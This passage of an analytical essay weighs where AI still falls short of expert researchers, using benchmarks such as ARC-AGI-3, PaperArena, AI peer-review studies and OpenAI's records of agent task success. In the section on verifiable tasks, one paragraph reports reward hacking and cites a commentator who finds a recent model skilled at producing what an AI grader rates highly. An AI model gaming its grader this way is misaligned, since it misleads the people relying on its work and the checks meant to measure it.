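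The best evidence for the gap comes from IntPhys 2, a Meta benchmark that shows a model a video and asks whether the events in it are physically possible. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the best models did only slightly better than chance. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* adds an example from image recognition. Some models correctly identified 99.6% of objects in ordinary poses but only 67.1% in unusual ones, such as an upside-down folding chair. People did equally well with both kinds of pose.

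Khoja and Hiscott nevertheless expect ordinary engineering to solve the problem, because models have improved quickly at related tasks. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in 2025; humans average 88.9%. On MindCube, which tests whether a model can keep track of its position in a space, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 scored 59.7%. These gains are good evidence about spatial reasoning but weaker evidence about intuitive physics, where they say only that improvement wouldn't surprise them.

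GPT-6 Astra also showed that a language model can learn how an unfamiliar environment works as it goes, if the environment is simple enough. ARC Prize let it run its own code while it played a maze game with guards and moving patrols. Astra wrote a program to solve the maze, added rules for combat, modelled how the patrols moved, and checked its predictions against what happened. That is roughly a world model in LeCun's sense, although a grid with fixed rules is much easier to model than a kitchen.

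How much this gap holds research back depends on the field. A biologist needs to understand what is physically happening when an experiment goes wrong, while a mathematician or someone training language models needs this much less. AI could therefore reach expert level in computational research while robots are still poor laboratory assistants.

### Reliability

In a 2023 interview quoted in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, Patel asked Sutskever what would be to blame if AI's economic value turned out to be disappointing. Sutskever thought disappointment was unlikely but chose reliability, because people would have to double-check every answer. He compared AI models to his Tesla, which seemed able to do everything but was still far from reliable enough to drive itself. The essay argues that some jobs require 99.999% accuracy, and that going from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%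 takes exponentially more training data.

Reliability is a matter of degree, and it varies widely between models built on the same basic technology. SimpleQA tests models on obscure factual questions without internet access. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of them, while Anthropic's Claude models did so far less often and came close to the human rate. A model can lower its rate by declining to answer when unsure, so Claude's lower rate doesn't necessarily reflect more knowledge. But declining when unsure is a large part of reliability, and Anthropic got much closer to that without building a new kind of model.

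Failure is also less harmful in research than in driving. A failed experiment may waste a day if somebody notices the failure. An unnoticed error is worse, because later work builds on it.

Reliability is the weakest candidate for a single missing capability because calling a model unreliable describes its failures without explaining them. A model may be unreliable because it forgot an instruction, misread a chart or met a problem unlike its training data. Each cause needs a different fix, and any of those fixes would make the model more reliable.

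### Ten abilities scored separately

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure several gaps at once. Its more than 30 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides intelligence into ten abilities, each worth 10 points. The division is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by analysing which test scores tend to rise and fall together.

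| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Long-term memory storage is the only ability on which GPT-5 scored zero. The tests include recalling the main conflict in a film that the user showed the model last weekend and applying an accounting format discussed earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues call this deficit perhaps the most significant bottleneck. They describe long context windows and document search as "capability contortions", in which a system's strengths mask a weakness. They also compare intelligence to an engine limited by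 its worst parts.

Their scores support a single bottleneck less than that comparison suggests. GPT-5 fell 43 points short of the full score, and memory storage accounts for only 10 of them. Retrieval and speed didn't improve between the two models either. But many of the remaining points are for skills that matter little in research, such as following a rhythm or moving a mouse pointer quickly, since the profile measures distance from a well-educated adult rather than a working scientist.

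The total also depends on how the scores are combined. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that a system could earn nine points for speed even if it remembered nothing, and asks whether anyone should call it generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses alternatives to the ordinary average, including the geometric mean, which multiplies *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root. GPT-5 scored 100%, 0%, 25% and 50% on the four parts of working memory. The ordinary average of these scores is 43.8%, but the geometric mean is 1.9% when a tiny positive number replaces the zero.

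Averaging ability scores lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, while multiplying them treats every ability as essential. Choosing either formula therefore assumes an answer to whether memory is a bottleneck. Testing that would require evidence from systems at work, such as how often a project fails because the AI forgot something. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their total score can be misleading and recommend reporting the full profile.

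Khoja and Hiscott later sorted the gaps by whether closing them would take ordinary engineering, a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, or a change as large as the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Khoja co-wrote the definition, and Hendrycks contributed to the article. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close every gap except memory storage, which they think needs a breakthrough like the reasoning models. Khoja put a 50% chance on a public model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. Their position combines both sides of the debate, because they see one missing capability and expect more of the same to supply the rest.

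The blog post *Continual Learning* objects that nobody can predict when such a breakthrough will come, because a score that stays at zero gives no trend to extrapolate. This was a fair criticism in 2025. Since then, models have begun to improve with practice at the board game Earthborne Rangers, which at least gives forecasters something to track.

Nobody appears to have published full scores for 2026 models, and the website of Hendrycks and colleagues lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd expects GPT-5.4 to score higher than GPT-5, especially on memory, if it runs in an agent harness. A gain on memory should count only if saved notes are a form of memory rather than another workaround for lacking it.

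### ARC-AGI as a test of adaptation

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, thinks the important gap is adaptation to unfamiliar problems. In his view, a model can do well on a task when its training data includes many similar problems, and still be poor at working out something new. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any human skill as efficiently as people do. Chollet's claim overlaps with Sutskever's complaint but is easier to test, because researchers can invent puzzles that no model has seen.

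In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. Both tests are meant to be easy for people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private version of ARC-AGI-1, and that each ARC-AGI-2 task was solved by at least two untrained members of the public.

OpenAI's o3 model reached roughly human level on ARC-AGI-1, and Chollet called it a "genuine breakthrough". Readers of *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* argued over whether the result counted, because o3 made 1,024 attempts at each task. One pointed out that o3 still had to choose a single answer without being told which attempts were right, and doubted that GPT-3 could have done this even with a trillion attempts. On ARC-AGI-2, the best score was 3.0% in May 2025. The top entry in that year's public competition reached 24%, and by September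 2026 the best score was 95.0%, according to OpenAI.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. An AI's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people, so an AI that gets through by trying everything scores badly. The Decoder explains that an AI gets no bonus for using fewer actions than people, and that later levels count for more because they require deeper understanding.

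The best score at launch was 0.50%. Soon afterwards, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By the end of July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 30.16%. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, so Astra's score on the hidden games may already have been above the average tester's.

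### What the harness changed

All those scores come from ARC Prize's standard harness, which leaves the model to decide what to write in its notes. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's memory management. In late July, OpenAI had reported a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deleting moves.

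| Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning and summarises |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (hidden games) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The harness gave the models better access to their own earlier work but no knowledge of the games or advice about strategy, so it is a good test of supplying a missing capability from outside. Astra's remaining failures on the standard harness seem to have come almost entirely from losing track of its work, since they disappeared when it could keep that work. The same kind of help tripled Sol's score but left it far from perfect, so poor memory was only part of Sol's problem. Astra must also have been better at working out the games.

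Astra's results with less reasoning support the same conclusion. With its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 35.2% on the standard harness and 96.7% on OpenAI's. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the second score is 34 points higher than Astra's score with maximum reasoning on the standard harness. Astra should have little private reasoning to preserve at the "none" setting, so much of the gain probably came from handling the record of the game better. TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a comparison that spread widely at Astra's launch, because the two figures come from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

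Some harnesses supply much more than memory. Researchers working with Duke University got Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on one game with a harness they had built by hand for that game, which they already knew. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize keeps such systems off its main leaderboard because it wants to measure the model's intelligence rather than the engineers'. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for agents, says Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its harness. This could mean that Opus 5 was also held back mainly by its set-up, but the figure is Strands Agents' own. ARC Prize generally doesn't verify ARC-AGI-3 results of this kind for its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, and they use public games that developers can study.

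### Did the gap close, or was the test too narrow?

One reading of this record is that ordinary progress closed the gap Chollet identified. Scores rose across models from two companies, and most of the rise happened on a harness that gave them little help. With OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. The baseline was the median among people who completed the level. Nobody has announced a new kind of learning that explains the rise, though the companies don't publish everything about how they train models, so one of them may have invented something important.

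Alternatively, ARC-AGI-3 may have measured something narrower than the gap. ARC Prize warned when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Keeping the test games hidden prevents a model from memorising the answers, but a company could still train it on thousands of similar games. Sutskever suspects that companies train for benchmarks in general this way. A model can also be efficient in actions but expensive to run. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, enough to pay for more than a thousand human attempts at the rates ARC Prize offered its testers.

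Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggesting that people may look back on Astra as the model with which AGI arrived. It also reports criticism that the top score relied on a harness that rival developers could not use. That criticism matters when ranking companies, but it matters less when asking whether a capability is missing, because a scientist using Astra would also get the harness's memory management.

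Both readings seem partly right. Astra also did much better than earlier models at Earthborne Rangers, which practice on grid puzzles doesn't easily explain, so it probably did get better at adapting to new situations. But OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks. If adapting to unfamiliar problems had been the only bottleneck, solving ARC-AGI-3 should have come with a much larger improvement at research.

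### One deficit or several

Sample efficiency is the best candidate for a common cause. A system that could learn from a handful of examples would need only a few corrections to improve at a job. It could also work out a new game quickly, learn physics from a modest amount of video, and make fewer mistakes in situations its training barely covered. Patel suggested to Sutskever that slow learning and the difficulty of teaching models on the job might be related, and asked whether he had one explanation for both. Sutskever pointed to people's value functions and to the principle he would not describe.

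However, existing systems can have one of these abilities without another. Astra can learn a game in fewer actions than people, but its weights are the same afterwards, so fast learning doesn't guarantee lasting memory. *Continual Learning* gives the Differentiable Neural Computer as an example of lasting memory that doesn't guarantee learning. This network can write facts to an external memory and read them back, but storing what happened in an experiment doesn't by itself make a system better at running experiments.

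Perception can also fail separately, since models have had trouble seeing puzzles that they could often reason about. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual reasoning test when they received the puzzles as text instead of images. An engineer also found that models did much worse on ARC-AGI puzzles after he enlarged them without changing the logic.

The lack of a world model may also cause poor sample efficiency, rather than result from it. LeCun's learner driver needs only ten hours of practice because she already understands roads, objects and motion. Her world model makes her sample-efficient, so a lack of sample efficiency cannot be the root of all the other gaps. Sutskever would answer that people also learn mathematics quickly, without an inherited model of the physical world. Both could be right, since the cause may differ from field to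 field.

The evidence better supports several gaps than one, with ordinary progress closing some much faster than others. Between May 2025 and September 2026, models went from failing at ARC-AGI-2 to nearly perfect scores, while models in general use still didn't update their weights to retain what they learned. A better learning algorithm could still fix all of these weaknesses, just as people seem to get fast learning, memory and physical intuition from one brain. To show that there is only one gap, somebody would have to build a model that learns from far less data and find that its memory, physical understanding and reliability improve as well.

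## Reading papers, answering expert questions and finding errors

Research usually starts with reading, which involves at least four abilities: answering expert exam questions, finding and summarising the literature on a topic, answering questions that require working through particular papers, and criticising a paper's methods. How AI compares with experts depends heavily on which of these a test measures. Research & Development World highlights a contrast between two tests in *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's HAI institute. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, models reached 93% in 2025, compared with 81.2% for experts. On PaperArena, where the questions require working through research papers, the best AI system scored 38.8%, compared with 83.5% for human experts.

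### Exam questions

Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote GPQA's 448 multiple-choice questions so that a web search would not reveal the answers. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people with or pursuing PhDs in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes they identified in retrospect. Skilled people from outside the field got only 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, although they could use the web and spent over 30 minutes per question on average.

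The 81.2% baseline is probably higher because it comes from GPQA Diamond, the hardest 198 questions. *Sanity Checks* describes these as the questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The full rule must be different, because the experts would otherwise have scored 100%. Still, choosing questions partly by whether experts could answer them should raise the experts' score. Models beat the experts even though the comparison favours people. GPT-4 scored 39% on the same questions when GPQA came out.

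Models have done about as well on other exams. They came within 0.4 percentage points of the best human experts on MMMU, a test built around diagrams, charts and tables. Stanford HAI reports that the best models beat the average human expert on ChemBench, a set of more than 2,700 chemistry questions, but struggle with some basic tasks. Chemists know some branches of their subject much better than others, so a model that knows every branch equally well could beat the average chemist and still know less about each branch than a specialist in it.

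### Finding and summarising the literature

Systems that search the literature and answer questions with citations have existed for several years. *NatureBench* (2026) lists PaperQA, PaperQA2 and OpenScholar among them, and the 2024 paper on PaperQA2 already claimed "superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge" in its title.

Literature search tools clearly help models answer narrow questions. LitQA2 is a set of biology questions whose answers typically appear in one specific paper. In *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of an open model, several models scored dramatically higher on LitQA2 when testers gave them the search tool PaperQA2. But the testers had loaded the tool's database with every paper the questions drew on, so the models had far less to search through than a researcher would. On the other tests the report took from the same collection as LitQA2,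 every model scored below the human experts.

Reviewing a whole topic is harder. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts compared pairs of literature reviews on the same topic, judging coverage, support for claims, structure, suggestions for further research and overall usefulness. AI drafts won 23% of their matches against human drafts on overall usefulness (208 of the 904 matches with a clear winner). GPT-5.2 was the best AI system overall, but human drafts did better on every measure. Claude Opus 4.5 did much worse than GPT-5.2, especially on coverage. However, GPT-5.2 ran as an agent and used about seven times as many tokens per topic, so the set-up may explain much of the difference.

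A 23% win rate is well below expert level, though both models are now about a year old. A fair comparison would also account for the hours people spent on their drafts, since an expert with only a few minutes would write a much worse review.

### Working through papers

*PaperArena* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents 784 questions based on 100 AI papers. Language models drafted the questions, then a team of PhD-level experts removed the trivial ones and rewrote the rest. One question requires the AI agent to calculate how much a method improved on an earlier one whose score appears only in another paper, so the agent has to follow the citation and find the right number there. It can use a web search, a PDF reader, tools for analysing figures and tables, and code.

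The "experts" who scored 83.5% were three PhD candidates, who answered 200 of the questions with help from Google and GPT-4o. GPT-4o also marked the answers and agreed with human markers about 98% of the time.

The best AI system, a team of agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell further behind the PhD candidates as the questions got harder. On questions with open answers, it scored 65% on the easy ones and 14% on the hard ones, while the candidates scored 88% and 82%.

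A modest difference at each step can produce a gap this large. Suppose a question takes six steps, close to the PhD candidates' average of 6.5, and any mistake makes the answer wrong. Someone who gets each step right 97% of the time will answer 83% of the questions correctly (0.97⁶), while someone who gets each step right 85% of the time will answer 38% (0.85⁶). These figures almost exactly match the two PaperArena scores. The calculation is rough, because real agents sometimes notice a mistake and recover, but it shows that an agent, like the even project described earlier, can score low without any one step being weaker than the rest.

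Wang and colleagues also found that fewer than 15% of the agents' failures were tool failures with outside causes, such as a dropped connection. In the rest, agents wrote faulty code, tried to read a figure from a file they had not opened, or rechecked something they already knew. They ran code more than five times as often as the questions required. When the researchers told a single agent which tools to use and in what order, it outperformed a team of agents that had to plan for themselves. It still sometimes gave the tools the wrong inputs, so poor planning was only part of the problem.

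The published PaperArena scores seem to stop with models from mid-2025, and current models may do far better. The gap in those scores is good evidence of what made such questions hard, but it doesn't reliably show how far behind AI is now.

*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) separated finding information from understanding it. It tested models on about 100 figures and 100 tables from biology papers, each in three ways: with an image of the figure or table, with the full paper, and with only the question, so that the model had to find the paper first. Models did well with the image, worse with the full paper and worst when they had to search. The figure or table was the same each time, so the drop must come mostly from finding the right place to look. Web search made models much better at finding papers, but they still had trouble with specialised databases and with supplementary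 files, which come in many formats.

### Criticising a paper

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) is the best comparison of AI and human reviewers. For the study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The human criticisms came from the journals' peer reviews. The AI reviewers were agents that could read the manuscript, figures, supplementary files and code, and could search the web except for the publishers' sites. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

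| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the top-rated human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often important. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 beat the top-rated human, and the other two models did not differ significantly from that reviewer. When the scientists judged whole reviews, they rated GPT-5.2's at least as good as the top-rated human's 48.6% of the time. Since a typical reviewer falls between the best and the worst, GPT-5.2 probably reached expert level at writing individual criticisms.

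Some features of the study may make the AI reviewers look better than they are. Each could make at most five criticisms, while human reviews averaged nearly nine. Reviewers who submit only their five strongest points should have a higher share of good ones, although Kim and colleagues consider the limit a stricter test for the AI. The papers appeared between 2020 and 2025 with public reviews, so the models could have seen some of those reviews in training. The ratings were also partly subjective, as two scientists rating the same criticism agreed on its significance only 60% of the time.

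A panel of AI reviewers would be a poor replacement for a human panel, because the models repeat one another. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism in about 21% of comparisons, compared with about 3% for two humans. Three AI reviewers together raised 46% of the points that the human reviewers had made. But about a quarter of the AI's criticisms did not appear in any human review, and 82% of those were correct, so adding an AI reviewer to a human panel should help.

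Human peer review is not a very consistent standard either. Kim and colleagues describe two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees independently reviewed the same submissions. One committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.

### Finding planted errors

Researchers plant known errors in papers and count how many a system finds, because rating a reviewer's criticisms doesn't reveal what the reviewer missed. Litvak did this with psychology papers in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026). In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), Nguyen, Hao and colleagues used papers from eight fields, including genomics and econometrics. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues planted errors in AI papers that members of their team had written.

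| Study | Papers | Best system | Errors caught by the best system | Errors caught by all systems together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak | 10 | GPT-5.5 | 71% | 93% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 24 | GPT-5.5 with a reviewing harness | 72% | 83% |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 5, in 15 altered copies | GPT-5 with a second model checking its findings | 60% | Only one system tested |

These rates depend heavily on how subtle the errors are. The models found almost every error in Litvak's first set, so he had to make the errors harder to find. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of theirs by hand and judged only 33 to be clearly valid, so even a perfect reviewer might not have reached 100%. The harness, which went through each paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary, also caught 12 percentage points more of the errors than GPT-5.5 did with a single prompt.

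In Litvak's test, all seven errors that every system missed were omissions. For one of them, he deleted a paper's statements that the researchers had registered their plans in advance and had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without those statements, a careful reviewer would ask whether the researchers had tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

None of the three studies reports how many of the same errors human reviewers would catch, so they can't show whether AI finds errors better or worse than experts do. *FLAWS* (2025), another benchmark for finding errors in papers, cites controlled studies in which expert reviewers missed major errors and recommended flawed papers for acceptance. An AI that catches 70% of errors may therefore already do better than a typical reviewer.

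### How many of the alarms are real

A system can catch more errors by making more comments. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, and 71 of them identified planted errors. The other 441 may be real faults in the original papers, trivial complaints or mistakes, and Litvak did not check which. Nguyen and colleagues put a reviewing tool online, where users liked 407 of its comments and disliked 283. A language model classified 109 of the disliked comments as false alarms. But users voted on only 2.5% of all comments, too few to estimate how often the tool is wrong.

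The best figure comes from Bianchi and colleagues, whose checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published papers. The researchers confirmed 263 of them, or 83%. But they were judging their own checker, and they had chosen papers in which it had already flagged at least one potentially serious mistake. Most of the mistakes were minor, such as a typo in a formula.

The 83% figure would not hold in a search for rare, serious errors, because the share of flags that are correct depends on how common the errors are. Suppose a checker reads 1,000 papers to find those with an error that overturns the main result. It catches 60% of them, the rate Bianchi and colleagues measured for planted errors, and wrongly flags 10% of sound papers, a rate chosen for illustration.

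| Papers with a serious error | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Flagged papers that really have a serious error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 180 | 70 | 72% |
| 100 | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| 20 | 12 | 98 | 11% |

The checker is equally good in every row. If only 20 of the 1,000 papers were flawed, an editor would have to investigate 110 papers to find 12 with serious errors, and would still miss the other eight. For 83% of its flags to be correct, the checker could wrongly flag only two or three of the 980 sound papers.

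A second check with the same error rates would leave about seven flawed papers and ten sound ones flagged, if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. That would raise the share of flagged papers that are actually flawed to 42%, but it would miss five more real errors. A second check by another AI model would probably help less, since models tend to make the same criticisms.

Some models report errors in nearly every paper they read. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), researchers gave three open models the full text of articles from eight journals and asked whether they contained "clear errors". One model answered yes for almost all the articles, and another did so for more than 90% of those in six of the journals. These answers may often be correct, because Bianchi and colleagues' checker flagged at least one mistake in 99%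 of AI papers, and most of the flags they examined were right. But a model that answers yes for nearly every paper can't help an editor decide which ones to retract.

### Which of these failures would count as a missing capability

A model can do well on an exam like GPQA and still fail on a research paper, partly because of how the exam is designed. GPQA's questions have been public for years, so a model may have seen some of them in training. Each question also comes with four possible answers, which narrow down the problem. Laurent and colleagues replaced an older biology benchmark with questions that were mostly new, had no answer options and were set in more realistic contexts. Accuracy fell by 26% to 46%, depending on the model and the type of task. Any of those changes could have caused the drop, but to the extent that familiar questions had raised the old scores, the drop reflects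 a flaw in the old test and not a loss of capability.

Models are weak at finding information, but ordinary engineering seems able to fix much of this. They did much better when testers gave them a search tool or showed them the right figure. In both cases the models still had to do the reading themselves, so their difficulty was with search and navigation. Better tools and more practice using them should improve both.

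Knowing a subfield's unstated assumptions is a better candidate. Papers leave out much of what everyone in the subfield already knows, and a reviewer needs that knowledge to tell a harmless omission from a serious one. Kim and colleagues traced most of the AI reviewers' incorrect criticisms to three weaknesses: they had a limited grasp of the subfield's methods, lost track of material across long papers and supplements, and treated minor issues as serious. People learn a subfield's conventions by working in it, much as Patel's biologist learned to read her own slides, so the first weakness may come from AI's lack of on-the-job learning.

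The models may also just lack information. A checklist could prompt a model to check whether the researchers had registered their plans, which would catch the omission that every system missed in Litvak's test. Giving AI reviewers a written guide to each subfield's conventions could test this explanation. If most of the incorrect criticisms disappeared, the models had only needed to be told the conventions. If they persisted, that would be evidence that some expert knowledge has to be learned through experience.

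AI reviewers also comment less on whether a paper is new or worthwhile. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, people wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those about novelty and the paper as a whole. The harness behind most of the AI comments checked each passage for particular faults, such as inconsistent notation and overstated claims, so the models had little reason to comment on novelty. The difference therefore may not show that AI lacks research judgement, the ability to tell which work deserves effort. Kim and colleagues instead gave their AI reviewers *Nature*'s general reviewing criteria, and the models' correct criticisms were more often significant than those of the best human reviewers.

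## Research tasks whose results can be checked

Much research work consists of tasks with a fixed test of success, such as getting a training run to finish, writing a program that gives the same output as an older one, or proving a stated theorem. AI has improved quickly at these tasks, and in mathematics it has helped settle questions that no human expert had been able to answer. But a good test makes success more likely in several ways, so these results may be weaker evidence of how well AI can do work that has no such test.

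### Why a fixed test helps

Reinforcement learning needs a grade for every attempt, and a fixed test provides one quickly. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a programming exercise. A program tests each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the steps in the successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to read the attempts, so a company can repeat the process across millions of exercises. Grading a choice of research question is much slower, because it takes an expert, who may have to wait years to see whether the question led to useful results.

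The method needs some attempts to succeed. If all 100 fail, they all get the same grade, and the algorithm has no basis for reinforcing some steps over others. Models therefore learn most from tasks they can already do some of the time.

A test also helps after training, because an agent can keep trying until it passes. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a success costs *c*/*p* on average when a program checks the attempts for free. If a person has to check each attempt, at a cost of *v*, the average rises to (*c* + *v*)/*p*. For example, if attempts cost $10 and succeed a quarter of the time, a success costs an average of $40 with free checking and $440 if each check takes $100 of an expert's time. Checking accounts for $400 of that $440, so a cheaper agent would save little.

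Benchmarks tend to use the same kind of task, because they also need a program that can mark the answers. Naam points out that this selects for clear-cut work and leaves out the messiness of real jobs. Training and testing therefore concentrate on similar tasks, and benchmark scores can rise faster than usefulness even if nobody is trying to game the benchmarks.

A model trained on tests can also learn to get a high grade without doing what the person wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the AI commentator Zvi complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wanted. He also finds it very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one reviewer's impression, but training on graded tasks would tend to produce this behavior.

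### OpenAI's record of real assignments

The most detailed evidence on ordinary research assignments comes from OpenAI's records, which cover work its staff needed done rather than benchmark exercises. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' unaided success rate doubled to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and nearly tripled to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours.

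Success on the longer tasks didn't lag behind, at least for tasks that fit within a working day. It should have if agents lacked something that long tasks require, such as lasting memory. The figures don't cover projects that last for months.

Success depended heavily on the type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures as reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The rows may overlap because some are broad categories and others are specific tasks.

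| Type of work | Estimated unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models | 25% |

Suppose a small project involves building infrastructure, launching a training run, monitoring it, analysing the results and communicating them. If success at one step didn't affect the others, an agent would complete all five without help about 5% of the time (0.43 × 0.35 × 0.79 × 0.58 × 0.69). Making launching, the weakest step, perfect would raise that to 14%, while making the other four perfect instead would raise it to 35%, so launching isn't a bottleneck.

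The low success rate for serving code is some evidence against Amodei's argument that a model can learn from a codebase what a new employee takes months to learn. OpenAI's agents can presumably read the serving code, yet they do worse at this than at anything else in the table. The code may leave out things an experienced engineer knows, or changes may be hard to test without running them on a large system, so the agents can't find their own mistakes. If engineers wrote down the missing knowledge and the success rate stayed low, testing would be the more likely problem.

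### How OpenAI estimated success

Under the method OpenAI described in September, an AI agent classified the sessions, and OpenAI grouped them by how long a person would probably have taken. It calculated success rates only for tasks whose outcome it could determine. Naam notes that OpenAI updated the method in November, so the later figures may be based on slightly different rules.

Leaving out uncertain cases can skew a success rate considerably. Suppose that 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 47 fail and 13 have an unclear outcome. The success rate among the clear cases is 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40%, if all the unclear cases failed, to 53%, if they all succeeded. The agents' mistakes can also be hard to see. TechRadar mentions that apparently finished assignments can contain errors that take people substantial work to correct. A classifier that missed these errors would count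 the assignments as successes.

Other features of the data make the agents look worse than they are. Researchers sometimes give an agent an ambiguous or impossible task, or one of its tools breaks. Naam tried to correct for this and still estimated that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes.

The September report also counted successes in which a person had helped. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. An intervention could be a short reminder or a correction that saved the whole task, and a reminder would be much easier to automate.

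Researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, which could raise the success rate even if the agents had not improved. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks. If monitoring grew from one-fifth of these tasks to three-fifths, the overall rate would rise from 36% to 57%. A change toward harder tasks could also hide progress. In September, OpenAI reported that researchers were delegating more high-level work. If the tasks in each length band became harder, the agents improved more than the figures suggest. Monthly success rates for each type of work would help separate these effects.

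Some evidence doesn't depend on the classifier. OpenAI teams have held office hours to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance has fallen at several of these sessions in 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. Researchers also post less in one of the main internal channels for technical help. They probably wouldn't ask their colleagues less if the agents' answers were usually useless, so agents seem to have become good at this kind of troubleshooting.

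The agents also had more resources by October. At list prices, the median researcher's agents cost just over $600 a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day on average, an elevenfold increase. Some of the rise in success may therefore come from running more agents for longer on each task.

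Researchers think the agents are worth having. In a survey of 101 OpenAI staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. If output depended only on team size, this would mean that 60 people with agents get as much done as 100 without, or about 1.7 times as much each. But the trade was hypothetical, and people are not very good at estimating such things.

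### Who had the ideas

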